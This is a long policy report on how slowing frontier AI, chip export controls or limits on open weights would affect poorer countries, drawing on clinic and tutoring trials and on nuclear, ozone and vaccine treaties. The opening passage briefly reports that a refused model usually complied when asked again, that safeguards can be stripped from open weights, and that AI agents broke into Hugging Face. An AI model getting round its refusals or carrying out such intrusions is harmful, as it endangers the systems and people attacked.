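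Open models are also cheap to use for attacks. UK AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. Anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards altogether, and the developer can't see who is using the model.

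Denying a data centre to a hospital in Ghana would not hinder a criminal, who can download open-weight models from anywhere and rent a few chips to run them. The risk depends on whether companies publish the weights of a dangerous model, and so far they are mostly free to decide that for themselves. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

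### Who gets the strongest models first

The strongest models for finding security flaws often go to vetted organisations first, as Mythos did when Washington eased its ban in June 2026. This makes sense because, as UK AISI points out, defenders who have the best closed models can use the months before an open model catches up to prepare.

It is unclear whether any of the defenders with early access protect networks in developing countries. Low-income countries would have difficulty getting early access, because few have an incident response team that could apply.

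A bank in Lagos without early access gets no head start, because it and its attackers can download the same open model on the same day. When a vetted company repairs widely used software, the bank benefits only after installing the repair. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Vetted companies in California are also unlikely to check a tax portal that a local contractor built for one government.

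Open models can help such defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

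It would be better to give the national response teams of poorer countries early access to the closed models, which would carry little risk of feeding the race. The teams would use the models over the internet and receive no chips or weights. The provider could restrict each team to scanning its own country's systems, log its requests and close the account if someone misused it. A hostile government could still try to use the model for attacks, so applicants would need careful vetting. According to Stanford FSI, charities already broker agreements between American AI companies and developing countries for specific uses, and cyber defence could be one of them.

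### Where the risk lies

Large-scale computing is most likely to feed the race when data centres provide it to customers whose owners they have not checked, because a rival can use it directly. Clusters of tens of thousands of chips under a government's own control come next, especially if that government has military ambitions. Publishing the weights of the most capable models has less effect on who leads than either of these, but it helps attackers more than any other kind of access. Pools of a few hundred chips, adapted open models, and supervised use of closed models for health, schools or cyber defence have almost no effect on the race.

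A pool of a few hundred chips will not stay harmless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, two years from now a pool of 750 H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the training would take about 14 months. The pool's users would still not be competing with the leaders, who would have more capable models by then, but they could produce a model as dangerous as some that companies now restrict to vetted users.

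## What would a slower frontier cost poorer countries?

A limit on frontier AI would delay whatever future models could do for clinics and schools, and poorer countries may need that help most. The World Bank reports that 89 percent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. People who oppose a slowdown can conclude that each year of delay means more deaths and less schooling.

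The same statement also supports the other side. In it the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, takes a similar view. *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, which he wrote with Dhar, argues that countries usually have the technology but lack the ability to deploy it at scale. If so, a pause would do these countries little harm, because they have yet to make much use of existing models.

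The disagreement is largely about why AI reaches poorer countries late. Suppose Kenyan clinics start using a new model two years after its release. If that lag is fixed, a one-year pause in 2027 delays their 2029 tools until 2030. If the lag comes from power cuts, missing records and slow purchasing, the clinics can use the year to catch up and lose much less. Better models might also shorten the lag, for example by talking fluently to people who can't read.

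### The trial in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. As the officer types, a language model checks the notes and gives feedback on the diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert for anything that looks wrong or harmful. The officer can ignore the feedback.

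Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision support tool. The officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore showed no clear benefit to patients.

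The officers' work did improve. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that experts found the diagnosis appropriate were about 70 percent higher with the tool, as were the odds for the treatment plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier comparison of 39,849 visits at Penda, found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

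Better decisions may still have helped some patients in ways the trial was too small to detect. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led to a specialist referral for a baby with a heart defect that Njeri would otherwise have missed. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that measuring a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

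AI Consult ran on a May 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was already behind the frontier. OpenAI reported that scores on its own health benchmark had doubled between GPT-4o and its successor, o3. By the time the results came out in the summer of 2026, the frontier had moved on for more than another year. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and call their result a benchmark for its time.

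A newer model probably would not have changed the result much. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72 percent. A stronger model might have spotted problems that GPT-4o missed, or explained its advice more persuasively. But getting officers to act on good advice would have helped more than correcting the few bad alerts.

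Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, so the tool had less to improve. A badly run rural clinic might gain more, though it would first need the electronic records that the tool reads.

### Tutors, shopkeepers and farmers

In teaching, AI has produced a stronger result with simpler technology. Pupils in Ghana practised mathematics by text message with an AI tutor called Rori, in two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. According to the World Bank, they gained nearly a full year of learning for about five dollars each. The evaluation dates from 2024, so the technology is at least two years old. Rori also worked on basic phones and weak networks, which suits remote schools.

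A business assistant in Kenya did less well. It advised small traders over WhatsApp on managing stock, answering customers and writing advertisements, but only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited. They were better at picking out useful advice and applying it. A more capable model might give better suggestions, but the weaker traders struggled to choose and use the ones they got.

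Another Kenyan tool, the PROMPTS chatbot for mothers, did better in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities. Mothers who could use it learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. As with Penda's assistant, the trial measured intermediate steps that may not always lead to better health.

Many of the most useful AI systems are predictive tools, such as weather forecasting models, rather than chatbots. Governments in lower-income countries mostly use predictive AI, and a cap on frontier language models would barely affect it. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans according to the risk. Some raised their spending on the farm by up to a third, while others saved as much as $560. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that in 2025 an Emirati-led programme texted forecasts of the start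 of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states.

All this evidence is limited. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Researchers may also be more likely to evaluate promising tools, so the average project is probably less successful than these examples.

### What the trials cannot measure

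The best argument against delay concerns future models, which field trials can't yet test. A future system might find a better malaria vaccine or a cheap drug for resistant tuberculosis. Malawi would benefit without owning any AI chips, because it could import the medicines. Delaying them would be a real loss, and nobody can estimate it well. AI wouldn't remove every delay, though, since a company that discovers drugs faster still has to test them on people, and trial capacity may become the new bottleneck. A limit could also exempt specialised scientific models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban tries to do.

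In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. If a one-year pause delayed that entire gain by a year, income in those countries would end up roughly 0.8 percent lower than it would have been, or $16 a year lower for someone who earns $2,000. Advanced economies would lose about 2.4 percent, because the scenario raises their growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent.

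The true cost to developing countries is probably below 0.8 percent, because much of the gain depends on wider use of existing tools, and a pause would not stop that. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap between rich and developing economies' expected productivity gains to wider adoption in the rich ones. The 0.8 percent estimate would be far too low if AI were about to transform economies, but then poorer countries might not share in the growth. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, expects them to get a relatively small boost from the first wave of such AI, while exporting becomes harder and capital flows to rich countries.

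### Why existing models go unused

In April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Barely a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so about one in 500 people there used it. That figure has surely risen since, but countries this far behind could still gain a great deal from existing models.

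Electricity and internet access are the most basic obstacles. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lacked regular power in 2024 and 68 percent lacked a consistent internet connection. More than 2 billion people worldwide are offline, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026). Text messages and voice calls get around some of these obstacles, as Rori did, but teachers still need power to charge tablets.

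Tools that work elsewhere can also fail in poorer countries. One system for detecting eye disease in diabetics rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients had a different profile. Retraining on local examples fixes this more reliably than waiting for a bigger model, and it requires people who can collect the examples.

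Somebody also has to act on what the tool finds. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for the same eye disease and saved thousands of them from blindness, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). The screening worked because a care network was already in place to treat the people it flagged. Many poorer countries rely on aid to help pay for such care, and that aid is shrinking. Latif cites a real-terms fall of 6 percent in 2024 and an estimated further fall of 9 to 17 percent in 2025.

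Some obstacles do involve chips. Gill and Dhar describe two engineers working on the same farming forecast, one in London who can try a new version every 30 minutes and one in Lagos who may wait days between attempts. A cap on frontier training would not lengthen the wait in Lagos, but tighter controls on chip exports might.

### Languages

The UN panel found that AI models can be less safe, as well as less capable, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Models produce harmful answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the panel's November work, reports that safeguards are also easier to get around in some of these languages. A ministry that relied on English test results could therefore unknowingly put an unsafe chatbot into a clinic.

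Safeguards can also miss local forms of harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A filter designed for English messages and bank transfers might not detect it.

The panel recommends public data sets and benchmarks for neglected languages, test questions written with native speakers, and regional safety institutes that can adapt the tests. This work needs linguists, recordings and time, and little of it depends on a larger model. Regional systems such as SEA-LION can sometimes do better in their own languages than the largest global models. In South Africa, Lelapa AI built InkubaLM from scratch in five African languages. Larger models may get better at neglected languages as a side effect of general progress, and a cap would prevent that gain, but public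 money for recordings would probably help Yoruba speakers more.

### What the race costs the same countries

An unrestrained race also harms poorer countries, and it may have begun to reduce their service exports. The World Bank reports that the amount of work sent to developing countries through one large freelancing website fell by 39 percent in 2025, with the steepest declines in the kinds of work that AI does well. Other studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, so the decline on one website may not reflect outsourcing as a whole.

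The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. But the jobs at risk in poorer countries include call-centre and office work, which has helped India and the Philippines to grow and provides a rising share of middle-class employment in developing countries. In India, advertisements for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI have already fallen, with entry-level workers most affected. A slower frontier would give these countries more time to train people for other work, though it would not bring back jobs that existing models can do.

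Cyberattacks would be a more sudden harm from a fast-moving frontier. Few low-income countries have a national team to respond to them. Attackers get stronger tools each time the frontier advances, because capable open models follow within months. A slowdown would give a bank in Lagos more time to repair its systems before the next generation of tools arrived.

The race also encourages governments to borrow for hardware. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* points out that one of the loudest advocates of national AI is Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. In February 2024 Huang told delegates from 150 countries in Dubai that "every country needs sovereign AI". A government that borrowed $100 million for chips over 12 years at 8 percent would pay about $13 million a year. After six years, when the chips were due for replacement, it would still owe about $61 million. A finance minister already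 servicing large debts might welcome a reason to wait. A cap on training would ease the pressure to keep up, but the chips would still age.

### Three kinds of limit

Slowing frontier development would affect poorer countries differently from other forms of restraint, such as chip controls or limits on publishing model weights. The table shows the likely effects on four users of AI, assuming that the limits on training and publication cover only new general-purpose models.

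| User | Cap on training frontier models | Limit on chip exports | Ban on publishing new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's clinics, which rent a closed model | The tool keeps working, but a better one comes later | Almost none | Almost none |
| Indian farmers who get monsoon forecasts by text | Almost none | Little, unless the forecasters need new chips | Almost none |
| A regional language model built on an open one | Better base models come later | Developers may have to rent machines abroad | Developers have to keep building on older models |
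| A tax office with a backup model on its own chips | Almost none | Replacement chips are harder to get | The backup slowly falls behind |

Poorer countries would lose least from a cap on training over the next few years, provided it applied only at the frontier. They would lose some future medicines and growth, but they would keep every tool in the trials above and benefit from the extra time. They would lose much more under a low ceiling like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, because it would also restrict national and regional training runs. Their losses would also grow with time. After a year's pause, most ministries would still be adopting existing tools, but after ten years they might have adopted them all and be waiting for more.

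Slowing the frontier need not slow the spread of AI. At the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, allAfrica reported. Money for connections, recordings and trained nurses would help AI spread without conflicting with a slower frontier.

Limits on chip exports would do little harm to people who only want to use a chatbot, because the model runs on computers abroad. They would hurt those who want their own machines, such as universities, start-ups, governments and the engineer in Lagos. Export limits would also benefit these countries less than a cap would, because American companies could keep racing. A Brazilian laboratory may wait months for a licence while the threats to Brazilian banks grow as fast as before.

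Of the three, a broad ban on open release would probably do the most harm to countries that want to adapt AI themselves. Local developers would have to build on ageing models or pay foreign companies, and could no longer use the latest systems while keeping sensitive records in the country. But these countries also have the weakest defences against criminals who use open models. A narrower rule could hold back only the most capable models until defenders had repaired the flaws those models can find. A clinic would then wait a few months for a model it probably doesn't need.

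## Have earlier bargains of access for restraint held?

A government that registered its chips, admitted inspectors or gave up large training runs would be trusting richer states to keep their promises for decades. Rich states have made similar promises before. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Under the Montreal Protocol, they offered extra time and money to countries that gave up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. COVAX, a scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, instead needed rich buyers to hold back from taking the first doses. The ozone bargain held well. The nuclear one was kept mainly by the countries without weapons, and COVAX delivered roughly what it had promised, but two years late.

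### Nuclear power in return for no nuclear weapons

The full text of the 1968 treaty is in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Four articles contain the bargain:

- Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
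- Under Article III, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material.
- Under Article IV, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others promise to do so, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".
- Under Article VI, every member promises to negotiate "in good faith" towards an early end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

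Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can measure a country's uranium, but they can't verify that states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires. Article VI contains no date, number or penalty, and Article IV doesn't specify how much help anyone will get with peaceful nuclear technology. The other members can't tighten these promises by themselves, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

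Most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Some of those states would probably have held back anyway, because they had a powerful ally or found the bomb too expensive.

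Developing countries have received help with radiotherapy, crop breeding and the like, but the sums are small. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation had a target of €96 million in 2024, enough to buy about 3,300 H100s at the 2025 price. Of the agency's 177 members, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. These counts don't measure the shortfall, because shares vary enormously. Members also give money and equipment outside the fund.

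### How suppliers tightened the terms

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and heavy water from the United States. India had not broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined, but the test exposed a gap in the treaty. Article III covered nuclear materials and equipment but not technology, and the treaty did little to discourage exporters from selling sensitive nuclear plants. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, secretly negotiated common export guidelines. French officials worried that buyers would see a "cartel" of countries that already had the technology, and many buyers did come to see the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group that way.

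The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about how strict to be. It resumed meeting only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone. The group now has 48 participating governments (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023), and its guidelines have become the global standard (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025).

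A country that signed the NPT expecting the "fullest possible exchange" of technology found that a smaller group, in which it might have no vote, could add conditions later. The group also made an exception for India, which had refused to sign the treaty and had tested a bomb. India got civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, while countries such as Indonesia had already promised not to build any. Suppliers had good reasons to close the gap exposed by India's 1974 test, but the exception is harder to defend as fair.

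### When a member broke the rules

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and IAEA inspections began in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested it had more than it had admitted, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea refused to let them into two sites. In April 1993 the agency's board declared it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, and a year later the board suspended all technical help except for medicine.

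Losing that help mattered little to North Korea, which wanted a bomb. In October 1994 the United States made a larger offer, under which North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors in return for power stations with about 2,000 megawatts of capacity. The first new reactor was due in 2003, but builders poured its first concrete only in August 2002. Two months later the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the reactors then stopped its oil deliveries. North Korea cited that decision when it ended the freeze. It expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it had left the treaty, and reportedly tested a bomb in October 2006.

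The inspectors had caught the problem within months. But other governments had no penalty that outweighed the value of a bomb, and both sides could claim that the other had broken the 1994 deal first. North Korea could also leave lawfully, since Article X allows any member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. An AI agreement might have more effective penalties, because an expelled state would need new chips every few years. But suppliers would also have to deliver on time, or a state that wanted to leave would have an excuse.

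Responding to a suspected breach with force can lead a state to shut out inspectors, as happened in Iran. In June 2025, after two decades of disputes, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States and Israel then attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. Since then, Iran has allowed almost no inspections, and lately it has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station. The agency could not verify what had happened to 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran has also declined talks on resuming inspections, saying the security situation makes them impossible, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

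Iran had been obstructing inspectors long before the attacks, so the attacks were not the only reason inspectors lost access. Still, Iran's case suggests that inspectors may know less after a military strike than before it. This matters for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban on superintelligence, which would allow strikes as a last resort.

### The promise to disarm

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. The United States and Russia hold 90 percent of these warheads, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Much of the reduction came through deals between the two countries. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and some countries are now adding warheads.

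In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended their review conference without an agreed text for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran refused to accept (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Russia, China and Iran also blocked a separate decision on improving the review process (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

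An agreed text would not have satisfied the countries without nuclear weapons either. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. By the last draft, delegates had also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Before members made the treaty permanent in 1995, countries without nuclear weapons could have threatened to let it lapse if the others did not disarm.

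Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Yet most countries without weapons would have accepted the weakened text, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York*. They still have a strong reason to stay in the treaty, because it also stops their neighbours from getting the bomb. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that members increasingly treat disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use as separate obligations, although they were meant to depend on one another. A developing country offered an AI treaty could reasonably expect any duty the leading states had left vague to be separated from the rest of the bargain in the same way.

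### Why the ozone bargain worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but the gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step of the phase-out by ten years. Later revisions required rich countries to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

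China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they wanted money and technology before they would join. They had a strong bargaining position because together they had about 2 billion people. If each person had used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the two countries would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it in proportion to their shares of the UN budget, and it covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory in India needed $1 million for a new production line, or $1.4 million for one that did not use CFCs, the fund would pay the additional $400,000. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs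 two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither side can outvote the other. The fund has received more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members could not trade CFCs with them, or import refrigerators and other listed products containing CFCs from them, unless the non-member could show that it was complying anyway. Members that fell behind usually got help and a new timetable first, but could later lose their treaty privileges. Every UN member state eventually joined. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

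The bargain had faults. Companies in India and South Korea complained that the firms owning the best substitutes refused to license them or asked too much. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed in 2016 to cut those too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

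Ozone depletion was unusually well suited to a treaty. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some could profit by selling the substitutes. Consumers hardly noticed the change, because a refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold. Anyone with the right instruments could check compliance from outside a country's borders.

### Why rich states bought the vaccines first

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set up COVAX in 2020 with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a fund for developing vaccines. Richer countries could pay to join, as insurance in case their own orders failed. Donors would fund doses for 92 lower-income countries. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect a fifth of the people in each participating country.

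COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, so it met only about half its target on time. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had received two. By the time the scheme closed in December 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses. Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths in the 92 countries, though earlier doses would have prevented more.

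In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so rich governments ordered from several companies, and some reserved enough to vaccinate their people several times over. They paid early, when manufacturers needed money to expand and COVAX was still raising funds. Countries that joined COVAX could still make their own deals, and no rule set aside a share of each factory's output for it. A minister who told voters to wait so that health workers in Malawi could go first would have taken a considerable political risk.

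COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government halted large exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries later donated surplus doses, but these often arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. Many also lacked the refrigerators and staff to use large deliveries quickly.

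### How AI differs

| | Nuclear technology | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Covid-19 vaccines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others copy it? | Only with large plants and scarce material | Yes, though the best substitutes needed licences | Only with specialised factories and know-how | Published models easily; advanced chips hardly at all |
| Who holds it? | Mostly governments and firms they license closely | A few chemical companies | Drug companies, often with public money | Private companies |
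| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over years | Within months as the virus changed | Within months |
| Do civil and military uses overlap? | Heavily | Hardly | Hardly | Heavily |

An agreement can't ration a model once anyone can download it. Dennis and colleagues point out that software spreads more easily than physical technology, and that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. Poorer countries therefore need a scheme like COVAX for advanced chips, where richer customers can place larger orders earlier, as they did with vaccines, but not for older chatbots.

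Chips are also the part of AI most like uranium. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, according to Belfield. This should make an AI agreement easier to enforce than the nuclear rules, at least for now. But Belfield adds that chip-based institutions would make much less sense if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for compute. This has already begun to happen, as the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb.

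A government can promise "the fullest possible exchange", but private companies may own what it has promised. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem by giving factories money to buy equipment and licences. An AI agreement that promised access to American models would need either a budget to pay for it or a law requiring the companies to provide it. Even then, a government could block delivery, as India did with vaccines and the United States did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

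The NPT has had the same text since 1968. The ozone treaty is much easier to update because two-thirds of its members, including a majority of developed and a majority of developing countries, can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical. The new schedule binds every member about six months later, without further ratification. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise a limit on training compute. Methods improve so fast that a technical body would probably have to adjust the limit between meetings, within bounds that members had approved.

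Helping a Chinese factory make refrigerators without CFCs gave China no military advantage, so the US Congress could pay for it. Congress would hardly pay for China's AI chips, but helping to pay for a few hundred chips in Ghana would be much easier. An ozone-style fund could therefore help keep poorer countries in an agreement, though it could not settle the rivalry between the United States and China.

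### What an AI agreement could borrow

A fund that pays the extra cost of compliance would suit AI well, because that cost is small and fairly easy to measure. For example, a 600-chip public centre in Kenya might need $1 million of security equipment and ten more staff, at $50,000 a year each, to keep its registers and test its models. That would come to $3 million over four years, compared with about $33 million for the chips, building, power and original staff. Rich states could pay fixed shares, as they do for the ozone fund, whereas the UN's proposed AI fund relies on voluntary contributions.

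However, a fund that paid only for compliance would not buy the centre. This mattered less in the ozone case, because countries already had the factories and only needed to change them. Most poor countries have little AI capacity to convert, so an AI agreement would have to cover a wider range of costs, including some of the chips. Donors would resist this, since all 600 chips in the Kenyan example would cost about $19 million, more than six times as much as compliance.

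COVAX's experience suggests that the contracts should set a fixed share of output and delivery dates for the buyer, who should have the cash before the agreement starts. Chips should come from plants in more than one country if possible, and exporting governments should promise in writing not to block deliveries to members that comply. Training engineers before the chips arrive would avoid the waste that followed late vaccine donations.

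Rich countries ended their use of CFCs 14 years before developing countries had to. The draft ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would require every member to register its larger chip clusters within 120 days. An AI agreement could include a grace period like the one for CFCs, making American and Chinese developers accept inspections and limits first and giving Kenya several years to set up its registers.

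A ten-year exemption from the limits on dangerous training, however, would be too risky. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, in ten years a run of that size would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 6 × 10²⁶ operations today, more than Grok 4 is estimated to have taken. The trend may not last that long, but it would be reckless to count on it stopping. The grace period should therefore cover paperwork, staffing and inspections, and the limits on the most dangerous training should apply to everyone from the start.

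The limit per person would also need changing. An allowance of 50 advanced chips per million people would let Malawi have about 1,000 chips and India about 72,000. India could put its whole allowance in one place and perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days at 40 percent use. A cap on each site would prevent this and do little harm to poorer countries, because hospitals and universities do not need a single large cluster.

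Denying chips to countries that stay out of an AI agreement closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but banning imports of goods made with AI, as Trager and colleagues' certification plan might do, does not. Members of the Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and concluded that it was not feasible. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether AI software planned its production.

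The requirement that decisions win a majority of each group would be the most valuable feature to copy. It would give countries such as Kenya and Indonesia a collective veto over spending, tighter limits and any new condition on access, and it would protect the suppliers equally. An inspector or technical body could still act at once in an emergency, and members would vote afterwards on whether to continue.

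Members of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to group China with the developing countries or the suppliers. The Montreal Protocol treated it as a developing country, and it received more from the protocol's fund than any other country. In an AI agreement, it would be one of the two main suppliers and one of the two main targets of any limit. If it voted with the developing countries, their majority might depend on a government with very different interests. If it sat with the suppliers, it would have to help pay and might refuse to join.

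## Would the United States and China accept limits?

No agreement to slow frontier AI can work without the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026, after two years without an official dialogue on the subject, as Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The meetings have produced a dialogue, an oral understanding about armed forces and plans for an emergency line, but no limit on training or releasing a model.

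### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover best practices and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and that China's public response was much vaguer.

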